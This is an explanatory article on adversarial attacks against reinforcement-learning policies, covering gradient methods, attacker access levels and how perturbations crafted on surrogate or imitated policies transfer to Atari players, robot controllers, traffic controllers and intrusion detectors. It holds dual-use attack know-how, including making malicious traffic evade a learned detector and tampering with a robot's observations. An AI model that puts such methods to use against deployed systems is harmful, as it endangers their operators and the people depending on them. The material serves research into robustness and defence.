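# Transfer of adversarial examples between reinforcement-learning policies, and black-box attacks through imitated copies

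## Policies, perturbations and what a black-box attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a neural network respond wrongly. The first cases came from image classification, where changes too faint for a person to notice made a network misclassify a picture. A picture built to fool one classifier often fools others trained for the same task, so an attacker who cannot inspect the target can develop the attack on a substitute network.

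In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its neural network to collect more. The result is a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that small changes to the input could severely degrade the play of trained Atari policies, and that changes computed on one policy also harmed others. This transfer was not guaranteed, because two policies that play the same game equally well might rely on quite different features of the screen. A classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, but a reinforcement learner gathers its own examples as it plays, so even the random numbers that initialise its network affect which situations it meets.

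The victim is the policy under attack. A surrogate is a model that the attacker has full access to and uses to craft perturbations against the victim. These perturbations transfer if they succeed on the victim.

### States, actions, reward and return

The usual formal model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

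In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the state is the internal memory of the game machine, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score, +1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one. The agent observes the screen, 210 by 160 pixels in colour, rather than the state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues turned each frame grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames as the network's input. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going, while several frames together give an approximate velocity, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The stack holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which Huang and colleagues scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

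When the agent receives only an observation of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds an observation function linking states to observations. The attacks considered here tamper only with that link, so they don't directly change the state, such as the real position of a ball. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such a perturbation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision.

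The return is the total reward. During training, algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

with the sum running on to the end of the episode. To judge a finished policy, Huang and colleagues summed the rewards of an episode without discounting, and "return" has that meaning below. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the return runs from −21 to 21.

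### Algorithm families

The training method behind a policy, its algorithm family, determines what the network's outputs mean and which situations it has practised on.

DQN, the deep Q-network of the 2013 Atari paper, learns action values. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The best possible values satisfy the Bellman equation,

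$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right)$$

with s′ the next state, and training pushes the network's estimate on the left towards the quantity on the right. The data come from a replay memory of the last million frames, out of which the algorithm draws small random batches. Many of those frames date from older versions of the policy, and some follow moves made at random for the sake of exploration, which makes DQN an off-policy method. Once trained, it takes the action with the highest value. The same input always gives the same action.

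The second large family of algorithms trains policies that output action probabilities. These algorithms play for a while, estimate how much better each action turned out than expected (its advantage), and make the good actions more probable. They are on-policy, meaning that each round of learning uses data from the current policy, or a barely older one, and then discards that data. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far one update may move the action probabilities, measured by the average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the old policy and the new. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which replaces the replay memory with many copies of the game running in parallel. Its network has two outputs on mostly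 shared layers, one giving the action probabilities (the actor) and one estimating the return to come (the critic), and a bonus for randomness discourages it from settling too early on one action. A2C is the same method with the parallel copies synchronised.

PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaces TRPO's constraint with something simpler. It computes the ratio between the new and the old probability of each action taken, and removes any incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. This makes it safe to pass over the same fresh batch several times. (The TRPO and PPO papers call their training objective a "surrogate" as well; it has nothing to do with an attacker's surrogate.)

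Controlling a robot arm or a steering wheel requires actions that can take any value in a range, so DQN's method of picking the best action from a short list doesn't work. PPO's network instead outputs the centre of a bell curve, and PPO draws the action from that curve. DDPG trains an actor, which outputs one deterministic action, and a value network, which evaluates that action. SAC is similar, but its actor is random and is rewarded for staying random. DDPG and SAC both learn from replayed data, so an off-policy method does not always have a deterministic policy, as DQN does.

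The margin is the gap between the victim's score for its chosen action and its score for the next best, and a perturbation must close this gap to change the action. DQN's scores are expected future points, while those of the probability-based methods are probabilities or their logarithms, so a margin of 0.1 in one is not comparable with a margin of 0.1 in the other.

### Crafting a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) requires the least computation of the standard ways to find an adversarial perturbation. Suppose first that the network is linear, with output w·x for input x. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the output changes most when each entry is +ε or −ε, matching the sign of its weight. Each entry contributes only a small change, but all the changes move the output in the same direction. With Pong's 28,224 inputs,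 weights of equal size and ε = 0.001, the output moves by about 28 times the size of one weight. With random signs, the changes would mostly cancel and typically move the output by only 0.17 times that size, so an attack must outperform random noise of the same size to be considered effective.

A real policy network is not linear, so FGSM uses the slope at the current input:

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

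Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for its output probabilities and J for a loss. Huang and colleagues used the cross-entropy between y and a distribution that puts all the probability on the policy's most probable action. This loss equals minus the logarithm of that action's probability under y, so increasing it makes the action less likely. The method treats the most probable action as the correct one, which assumes that the policy plays well. An attacker who wants one particular wrong action instead reduces the loss for that action.

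DQN needs an extra step. Its choice is all or nothing: nudge a pixel and the top action nearly always stays the same, so the slope of the choice is zero almost everywhere and FGSM has nothing to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the action values through a softmax,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

which turns them into smooth probabilities. The gradient of the loss then lowers the value of the chosen action and raises those of its rivals, the closest rivals most. The softmax serves only to craft the perturbation. In play the victim still takes the highest value.

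FGSM trusts a slope measured at one point. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each. In the form that Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give,

$$x_0^* = x, \qquad x_{k+1}^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\left(x_k^* + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_k^*, y; \theta)\right)\right)$$

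where α is the step size and the clipping pulls every entry back to within ε of the original and inside the range of valid inputs. (It climbs the loss, despite the name.) FGSM costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD costs tens to hundreds by the estimate of Schott and colleagues, and that matters when the victim acts many times a second.

The budget ε limits the size of a change, so its meaning depends on how size is measured. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. To compare the three, Huang and colleagues set each limit to the size of a perturbation that changes all d inputs by ε, which makes the L2 limit ε√d and the L1 limit εd. For Pong with ε = 0.001, the limits are 0.001, 0.168 and about 28. Under the infinity norm, every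 pixel may shift by a thousandth. Under L1, the attacker may concentrate the whole change in 28 numbers and turn them from black to white. In one Pong example, the best L1 perturbation painted a fake ball below the real one. At equal ε, the L1 attacks cut returns most, but a viewer could see them.

With ε = 0.001, the infinity-norm attack cut the victim's return by at least half in many cases. One grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so saving the perturbed frame as such an image erases the change. An attacker therefore couldn't deliver it through the screen, and would need access to the numbers inside the victim's own software after it converts the frame from 8-bit values.

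Perturbation budgets also do not carry over from one task to another. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured budgets in raw sensor units and used up to 0.20 on some simulated robots but no more than 0.007 in a driving simulator.

### What the attacker knows

Both methods need a network to differentiate. Whether that can be the victim itself depends on the attacker's access, which roughly forms a ladder.

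1. With full access, the white-box case, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and computes gradients on the victim directly. Every lower rung is some kind of black box.
2. With the environment and the algorithm, the attacker can run the game and knows the training method, its settings and the network design, but lacks the victim's random starting weights. They train a policy of their own, a retrained surrogate.
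3. With the environment only, they do the same and have to guess the algorithm. Huang and colleagues tested both this case and the previous one. The black-box setting of *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise grants free interaction with the unattacked environment and no information about the target.
4. With queries that return scores, the attacker submits observations and reads off action values or probabilities. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such answers to train an imitated surrogate, one fitted to reproduce the victim's behaviour. They also estimated the gradient without any surrogate, by nudging each input up and down in turn. That takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a single Pong observation, before any shortcuts.
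5. With queries that return actions, only the chosen move comes back. A copy can still learn from it, but the answer no longer reveals how close the decision was.
6. With recordings only, the attacker has logs of what the victim observed and did, and cannot ask about situations of their own choosing.

The order is loose because these levels of access involve two different resources. Retraining a surrogate requires the training environment but no contact with the victim, while imitating the victim requires its inputs and outputs and, in principle, no environment. Anyone can download an Atari emulator, but a warehouse robot may be easier to film than to simulate. Some attackers have a bit of both. Fan and colleagues gave theirs 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, totalling 6,000 steps, and a matching simulator to train in. Andam and colleagues studied attackers with too little access to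 train a surrogate, including some who can read the observations but not the actions and others who can read nothing and only inject changes.

At every level of access, the attacker must also be able to alter what the victim observes. Researchers studying transfer mostly assume this ability, though it may be the hardest part of an attack in practice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use malware in the software that processes camera images, or interfere with the wireless link between a robot and its computer. Most attacks must also read the current observation before changing it, because the gradient depends on it. Andam and colleagues compare this to a man-in-the-middle attack on a network, and compare altering observations without reading them to spoofing a GPS signal.

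In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) measured how much each level of access to the victim helps an attacker. The victim was a PPO controller of one simulated road junction in Cologne. The attacker could add up to ten phantom vehicles per lane to the reports from one approach road and change nothing else. The average wait was 5.3 seconds without an attack. It rose to 9.8 seconds when the attacker inflated the reports at random, to 15.4 with an imitated surrogate, and to 17.5 when the attacker knew nothing and always reported the longest queue allowed. In a separate comparison, the wait was 16.4 seconds with the surrogate and 17.0 with the victim's own gradients. When a white-box attacker could change any reported number in either direction, the wait rose to 56.4 seconds.

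Knowing the controller therefore helped the attacker very little here, but this is specific to a set-up in which the attacker could only increase two numbers and had almost no choice of direction. In Pong, each of 28,224 numbers can go up or down, and the difficulty is finding the right combination of signs. The junction figures also come from one of the more fragile controllers. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the surrogate attack on five independently trained controllers, the wait rose on average from 5.4 seconds to 11.9.

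### Two measures of success

Researchers score attacks in two ways. The action-flip rate is the share of observations for which the perturbation changes the victim's action. The loss of return is the drop in the reward the victim collects over an episode. The flip rate is easier to measure because it requires only a set of stored observations and the victim's actions on their clean and perturbed versions, while the loss of return requires playing whole episodes under attack.

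The share of actions an attack flips on stored observations can be a poor guide to how much reward the victim loses. While the ball in Pong travels away from the agent's paddle, a wrong move does no harm because there is time to correct it, so an attack could flip most decisions in that phase without winning a point. Yet 21 flips out of many hundreds of decisions are enough to lose the game if each comes as the ball reaches the paddle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that steering an agent to a poorer action at each step may not reduce its cumulative reward much, and that damage can take several steps to appear. Tests on stored observations also miss how errors compound, since one flipped action can lead the victim into positions it never met in training, where it may play badly without further attack.

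A policy that draws its action at random will sometimes choose different actions for two identical inputs, so a fair flip rate compares the most probable actions. The flip rate doesn't apply to continuous control, where researchers instead measure how far the action moved.

Return can also fail to reflect an attack's harm. Fan and colleagues cite earlier attacks that made controllers violate their safety limits without lowering task reward, so they measure a separate safety cost. But an attack that crashes the robot early leaves fewer steps in which cost can accumulate, so the total may be lower than for a milder attack. They therefore also report violations per step and how often episodes end early.

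## How far attacks carry over between training algorithms

Attacks made for one reinforcement-learning algorithm transfer to others for some pairs of policies and fail badly for others, although a 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues describes the transfer as significant. The results differ partly because the experiments varied different things. Two policies for the same task can differ in the algorithm that trained them, in their architecture (the number, kind and size of the network's layers), or only in the seed, meaning the random numbers that set the starting weights and drive the rest of training. If an experiment changes all of these together, we can't tell which one weakened the attack. Some policies also play badly under random perturbations of the same size, which makes the results harder to interpret.

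### The Atari measurements

Huang and colleagues trained policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using A3C, TRPO and DQN on each game. For each game and algorithm, they started five training runs from different seeds and kept up to three policies whose final scores were within 80% of the maximum. Some combinations did poorly, and Seaquest with A3C produced only one usable policy, so there was no second A3C policy for crafting a same-algorithm attack.

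The policies differed in training algorithm and seed, but all used the network from the 2013 DQN paper, which has a convolutional layer with 16 filters, another with 32, and a layer of 256 units. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim would also have to guess its architecture, and these experiments don't measure how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

Huang and colleagues used FGSM, computing the gradient on the victim itself, on another policy trained with the same algorithm, or on a policy trained with a different algorithm. They tried every available pairing and averaged the return over ten episodes for each result. Training a surrogate took them about two days on a rented cloud machine, and an attacker has to do this only once.

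Attacks with full access did the most damage, attacks from a policy trained with the same algorithm did less, and attacks from a different algorithm did the least. Little more than this ordering can be taken from the results with confidence, because Huang and colleagues plotted return against ε and printed no values. In most games the cross-algorithm attacks still lowered the return significantly, especially at larger ε. The comparison is least informative at large ε, because a Pong victim can't score below −21 and a mediocre attack can reach that score as well as a good one, so knowing the algorithm matters most when ε is small.

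The L1 attacks were an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, an L1 perturbation crafted on a different algorithm's policy did nearly as much damage as one crafted on the victim policy. The fake ball in Pong suggests a reason, since any policy that plays Pong has to respond to balls.

Huang and colleagues did not include a random-noise baseline. This is probably a minor omission for the infinity norm at ε = 0.001, because the effects of random signs mostly cancel. The omission is more serious at larger budgets, because it is unknown how much of the drop in return would have occurred with random noise alone.

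When the attacker had full access to the policy, attacks hurt DQN policies more than A3C and TRPO policies, particularly under infinity-norm perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. If an attack crafted on an A3C policy works well on a DQN policy, the curves therefore don't show whether the two policies rely on similar features of the screen or the DQN policy is vulnerable to almost any perturbation.

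### When only the seed differs

A useful baseline is how much an attack weakens between policies trained with the same algorithm. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested a pair of policies about as similar as possible. They trained a DQN on a version of Pong with three actions (up, down, stand still). At intervals during training, they copied the network, drew 100 observations from its replay memory, and perturbed each one so that the network would choose a randomly picked action other than its best one.

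They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which finds the few inputs with the most influence on the attacker's target output and changes those. Then they trained a second DQN with a similar architecture on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected the second network.

The two networks learned from identical experience, so their weights differed only because of random initialization and randomness in training. Even so, up to 30% of the perturbations lost their effect. A real attacker's surrogate would gather its own experience, as each of Huang and colleagues' same-algorithm policies did, so 70% probably overestimates the share of perturbations that would work for such an attacker.

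The 70% figure has other weaknesses. It measures affected decisions, not lost points. The networks were weak players, winning about 51% of the time after 16 hours of training, and a half-trained network may well have narrow margins between its three actions. Behzadan and Munir didn't test random noise on the second network, so noise might also have changed its action on some of the observations counted in the 70%.

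### One-way transfer between robot controllers

In continuous control, how well attacks transfer between two policies depends heavily on which of the two they were made against. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, measured transfer between controllers for three simulated robots, using what they call adversarial states.

To find an adversarial state, they start from a run in which the robot stays safe and shift its physical state at one moment, changing each number, such as a joint position or velocity, by at most ε. The policy then carries on from the shifted state. If the robot later breaks a safety rule, the shifted state is adversarial for that policy. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rule is that the body must stay above a certain height and not pitch too far forward.

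Unlike the perturbations in the Atari experiments, this one changes the robot's actual position, as if it had hit a small bump. The policy observes that position correctly and still fails. The attack happens only once, while Huang and colleagues' attack altered the observations throughout the game. Xiong and colleagues also searched without gradients, using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next state to try.

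For two policies A and B that control the same robot, they then computed a transfer ratio:

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{\text{adversarial states found on } A \text{ that also make } B \text{ fail}}{\text{adversarial states found on } A}$$

On Hopper, with ε = 0.001, the A2C policy failed from 98% of the states found on PPO and 97% of those found on TRPO. The PPO policy failed from only 13% of the states found on A2C and 23% of those found on TRPO. An attacker would therefore do much better using a PPO surrogate against an A2C victim than the reverse.

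This asymmetry could be explained if the states from which PPO fails are a small set lying almost entirely inside a much larger set from which A2C fails. A2C would then fail from nearly all of PPO's bad states, while PPO would withstand most of A2C's. Another part of the experiment, in which Xiong and colleagues shifted states at random within the same ε, gives this explanation some support. The A2C policy failed in 1.29% of those trials and the PPO policy in 0.41%. However, the Bayesian search succeeded more often against PPO (5.27% of its trials) than against A2C (2.18%), so PPO was not more robust in every sense.

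The random trials also give a rough noise baseline, though not a proper one for transfer. Even PPO's 13% is about thirty times the rate at which random shifts made it fall. But in the random trials each policy started near its own trajectory, whereas in the transfer test A2C started from a position in the middle of PPO's run. Two controllers can hop quite differently, so A2C might fall from PPO's mid-air posture even without a shift. Starting A2C from PPO's unshifted states would show whether it does, but the transfer ratios don't include that control.

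Results on the other two robots depended heavily on the particular policy. On the four-legged Ant, states found on the DDPG policy made every other policy fail at least 78% of the time. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, states transferred less in general, and those found on the SAC policy seldom worked on anything else. Xiong and colleagues took the policies ready-made from a public collection and compared only one per algorithm on each robot, so the algorithm and the seed changed together. A second SAC policy might have behaved quite differently from the first, so these results don't establish that DDPG makes a good surrogate and SAC a bad one.

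### Perturbations that work in another game

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found that many perturbations still seriously harmed performance when carried from one Atari game to another, and from ordinary policies to policies trained specifically to resist perturbations. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that attacks transfer less well the more the policies or their tasks differ.

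Korkmaz took a single observation from a random moment of play and computed the smallest change that would make the policy choose a worse action there. Korkmaz then rescaled this change to a set L2 norm, κ, and added it to every observation of a different episode, whereas FGSM applied at every frame computes a new perturbation each time. Korkmaz chose κ just small enough that random Gaussian noise of the same norm made no significant difference to the score. If a fixed direction lowers the score sharply at this norm and random directions don't, Korkmaz calls it a high-sensitivity direction.

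It may seem odd that one fixed pattern could mislead a policy in many different situations. Korkmaz gives a simple case in which it must. Let the policy be linear, so that the score of action a in state s is $w_a \cdot s$, and add a multiple of the weight vector of some action b to every state. The score of b changes to

$$w_b \cdot (s + \epsilon w_b) = w_b \cdot s + \epsilon \lVert w_b \rVert^2$$

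The increase in b's score doesn't depend on s. If the other actions' weight vectors don't point in nearly the same direction as b's, a large enough ε gives b the highest score in every state, so the policy always takes action b. The return drops if b is a bad choice in many of the states that matter. With thousands of inputs, a random vector of the same length is almost perpendicular to every $w_a$, so it barely changes any of the scores.

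Something similar happened in the real games. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that the perturbation changed became the same action, and the climber got stuck. In JamesBond, the fixed perturbation did more harm than perturbations computed separately for each frame, because it kept forcing one action that stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

Korkmaz measured damage by

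$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}}$$

where the maximum is the policy's clean score, the minimum is its score when it picks the worst action at every step, and the remaining term is its score under the perturbation. An impact of 50% therefore puts the policy halfway between its normal play and the worst play possible, which is not quite the same as losing half its points.

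For the resistant victims, Korkmaz used policies trained with SA-DDQN, a form of adversarial training. The surrogates were ordinary policies trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. The impacts, averaged over ten episodes, were:

| Victim's game | Random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from a different game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| Pong | 1.9% | 100% | 65.9% |
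| BankHeist | 6.1% | 75.8% | 24.1% |

For RoadRunner and Pong, the perturbation from a different game was computed on CrazyClimber, a climbing game. Surprisingly, it moved a hardened Pong policy about two thirds of the way to the worst possible play, while noise of equal length moved it only 2%. Even more surprisingly, it did more damage in RoadRunner than a perturbation computed on RoadRunner itself. The BankHeist result is closer to the usual expectation, since the perturbation from a different game was much less effective there.

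Korkmaz's surrogates and victims all belong to the DQN family, so these figures don't test transfer from DQN to A3C or PPO, and they contradict Huang and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Korkmaz's claim of independence from the algorithm refers to transfer from ordinary to adversarial training. A further test on Pong varied the network design and the replay method, and perturbations crafted on one variant had an impact of 97% or more on all four, whether they came from Pong or from another game. But these variants were also all in the DQN family, and Pong was the most fragile of the games Korkmaz tried.

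The method used to compute the perturbation also mattered a great deal. Ordinary victims were tested with the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest L2 change, and with an elastic-net method, which also penalises the L1 norm and so concentrates the change in fewer pixels. With the elastic-net method, perturbations from another game had impacts between 31% and 99% across six games, including 99% in CrazyClimber. With Carlini–Wagner, the impact was above 90% in Pong and RoadRunner and 30% in JamesBond, but below 4% in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, no more than that of random noise. Sparse perturbations transferred better between games, much as Huang and colleagues' L1 attacks transferred better between algorithms.

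### Policies that learn from the same data

Two recent comparisons cover transfer between policies that learn from a fixed dataset. Because these policies don't gather their own experience, that source of difference between them is largely absent.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, attacked intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic and label each connection benign or malicious. They trained the detectors by reinforcement learning on a public dataset of recorded traffic, with 76 numbers per connection. To make malicious connections pass as benign, the attacker adds the same fixed change, called a universal perturbation, to every input. The attacker may directly alter only five of the numbers, such as the packet count and the duration, and then recalculates the quantities that depend on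 them, such as packets per second, to keep the record consistent.

The transfer test used four detectors. Three were trained with DQN, PPO and A2C and shared an architecture of four hidden layers of 64 units. The fourth was a DQN with six layers of 128 units, so the test can compare a change of architecture with a change of algorithm. The attack budget was 0.15 in the L2 norm. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack's performance on detectors other than the surrogate as decent, and present the rates in a colour-coded grid without discussing individual pairs. They included no random-noise baseline in the transfer test.

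The budget was also at the top of the range they studied. When the attacker had full access to a DQN detector, about 20% of malicious connections evaded detection at a budget of 0.04 and 72% at 0.09. A transfer test at 0.04 would have been more informative about small perturbations. Merzouk (2024), in a thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, had also tested white-box and transferred attacks on such detectors and examined how training settings affect robustness.

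A detector of this kind is more like an image classifier than a policy that plays Atari games, because it judges each connection separately and an early mistake doesn't lead it into unfamiliar situations. Successful transfer here is good evidence about detectors but weaker evidence about policies that act over long episodes.

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, provide the most complete set of numbers, and they did include random noise. Their policies control a simulated robot arm from camera images, but they learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded human demonstrations, with no reward involved. This isn't reinforcement learning. The comparison is still relevant, because the policies act over many steps and the five training methods differ at least as much as DQN and PPO do:

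- Vanilla BC predicts the demonstrator's action directly.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of past observations and outputs a mixture of several likely actions.
- IBC learns to score actions and searches for the best-scoring one.
- Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions.
- VQ-BeT uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict coded chunks of behaviour.

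All five process images with a ResNet-18, each with its own trained weights, but they differ in algorithm and in the rest of the architecture. Kalra and colleagues again used a universal perturbation, with a budget of 0.0625 in the infinity norm, or 16 grey levels out of 256. That is more than sixty times the 0.001 that was often enough to halve an Atari policy's return when the attacker had full access to the policy.

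On a task called Can, in which the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another, the victims succeeded in the following percentages of trials:

| Perturbation crafted on | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 76 | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Random noise | 72 | 83 | 99 | 93 |
| Vanilla BC | 2 | 48 | 31 | 91 |
| LSTM-GMM | 24 | 48 | 61 | 83 |
| IBC | 47 | 57 | 88 | 84 |
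| Diffusion Policy | 1 | 11 | 0 | 50 |
| VQ-BeT | 46 | 52 | 50 | 30 |

IBC is excluded as a victim because it succeeded in only 2% of trials without any attack. When the surrogate and victim use the same algorithm, they are trained separately and have different weights.

Noise did little on this task, so most of the damage comes from transfer. A perturbation crafted on Diffusion Policy almost completely disabled Vanilla BC and halved VQ-BeT's success rate. But one crafted on Vanilla BC left VQ-BeT's success rate at 91%, about the same as with noise.

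The ordering that Huang and colleagues found holds only partly. Kalra and colleagues conclude that a transferred attack is generally strongest when the surrogate uses the victim's own algorithm. This was true when the victim was Diffusion Policy or VQ-BeT. When the victim was LSTM-GMM, a Diffusion Policy surrogate lowered its success rate to 11%, while another LSTM-GMM policy lowered it only to 48%.

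On Square, a harder task in which the arm must fit a nut over a peg, attacks transferred much better in one direction than the other, as on Hopper. Perturbations crafted on Diffusion Policy reduced Vanilla BC's success to 4%, compared with 64% under noise. Perturbations crafted on Vanilla BC barely transferred to Diffusion Policy, which still succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 96% under noise.

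On Lift, where the arm only has to raise a cube, an attack can lose much of its effect when only the training seed changes. With full access, the attack cut Diffusion Policy's success rate from 100% to 47% and VQ-BeT's from 100% to 41%. When the perturbation came from another policy with the same algorithm and architecture, Diffusion Policy still succeeded 97% of the time and VQ-BeT 100%. Vanilla BC's success rate fell to 7% under full access, but only to 77% when the perturbation came from a separately trained copy. The task seems to matter as much as the algorithm here. Lift tolerates clumsy movements, so only a strong attack causes a failure, and transferred attacks are usually too weak.

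The noise row also changes how to read the headline figures. Kalra and colleagues report that transferred attacks reduced success by up to 88% on Lift. That figure comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. Random noise alone lowered the same policy's success to 41%, so more than half of the reduction needed no surrogate. The remaining gap between noise and attack is uncertain, because this victim's results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points under noise and 19 under the attack. The 99% reduction on Can is much safer to attribute to transfer, because noise scarcely affected the victim, Vanilla BC.

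### Surrogates that transfer well

In several of these experiments, the choice of surrogate mattered more than whether its algorithm matched the victim's. The same pattern appears in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn to predict how their environment will change and practise in imagined episodes. The four have the same general structure and differ mainly in how they learn to compress camera images into an internal state. The researchers used a multi-step version of FGSM to craft perturbations on each agent and applied them to the other three, on one task that involved moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target.

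Damage is reported as a transfer drop, which is one minus the fraction of the maximum score of 1,000 that the victim earned on average. The average covers six perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.16. Perturbations crafted on Dreamer-InfoNCE caused a drop of 0.76 to 0.77 in the other agents, and those crafted on the original Dreamer caused a drop of 0.55 to 0.56. For each surrogate, the drop was almost the same across the three victims, so nearly all of the difference came from the choice of surrogate.

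The absolute size of these drops is harder to interpret. The measure divides by the maximum score rather than the victim's normal score, so an agent that normally scores 900 out of 1,000 shows a drop of 0.1 even without an attack. The transfer test also has no random-noise baseline, and noise alone can have a large effect. In the same researchers' main experiments, it lowered the four agents' scores by 18% to 40% on a similar scale, averaged over ten tasks.

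An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate will work best can craft the attack against many at once. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, trained a neural network to lower the combined return of a varied set of surrogates. The network takes the victim's observation as input and outputs a change of at most ε to each number. They built the set of surrogates for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, from 21 versions of the physics, five reward functions, five action spaces, four network structures and four algorithms: DDPG, SAC, PPO and NAF, a version of Q-learning for continuous actions.

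Pan and colleagues then attacked victims whose physics, action space or network structure differed from those used to train the attacking network. The network did more damage than one trained against a single surrogate, and sometimes more than attacks with full access to the victim. They suggest that training against varied surrogates makes the attack more reliable as well as more general. When they varied everything together, including the algorithm, the attack on NAF and DDPG victims was about as strong as the full-access attacks. Both algorithms were in the set of four, so this result may not show transfer to an unfamiliar algorithm. The plots compare the attack with other attacks, but not with random noise.

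The attack was weakest when the victim had trained for a different reward, though it still had some effect on Walker2d. A different reward amounts to a different task, and a robot trained for another task may not respond to the same features of its observations. Pan and colleagues infer that keeping the reward function secret would protect a policy better than hiding its network structure or the physics of its training environment.

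## Why small perturbations lose their effect on another policy

To change the victim's action, a perturbation has to close the margin between the scores of the chosen action and another action. A perturbation crafted on another policy pushes partly in the wrong direction, so it needs a larger budget to close the same margin. Treating the victim's network as linear around the current observation gives a rough estimate of how much larger.

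### The budget needed to flip an action

Let m be the victim's margin over one rival action, and let g be the gradient of the rival's score minus the chosen action's score. A small perturbation η then narrows the margin by g·η. The attacker has only the surrogate's gradient, ĝ, and takes the FGSM step η = ε sign(ĝ). Where the two gradients have the same sign for an input, the change to that input narrows the margin by ε times the size of g there. Where the signs differ, it widens the margin by the same amount. Adding up over all inputs gives

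$$g\cdot\eta = \epsilon\, A\, \lVert g\rVert_1, \qquad A = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. A is the sign agreement between the two gradients, weighted by how much each input matters to the victim. It runs from −1 to 1. The action flips once

$$\epsilon > \frac{m}{A\,\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

An attacker with full access has A = 1. Any other attacker needs a perturbation budget 1/A times as large, and if A is zero or negative, no budget is enough in this approximation.

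In an invented example, the margin is 0.5, the absolute entries of the gradient sum to 250, and the Pong observation has 28,224 inputs.

| Source of the perturbation | A | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own gradient | 1 | 0.002 |
| A surrogate's gradient | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Random signs, all inputs weighted equally | about 1/168 | about 0.34 |

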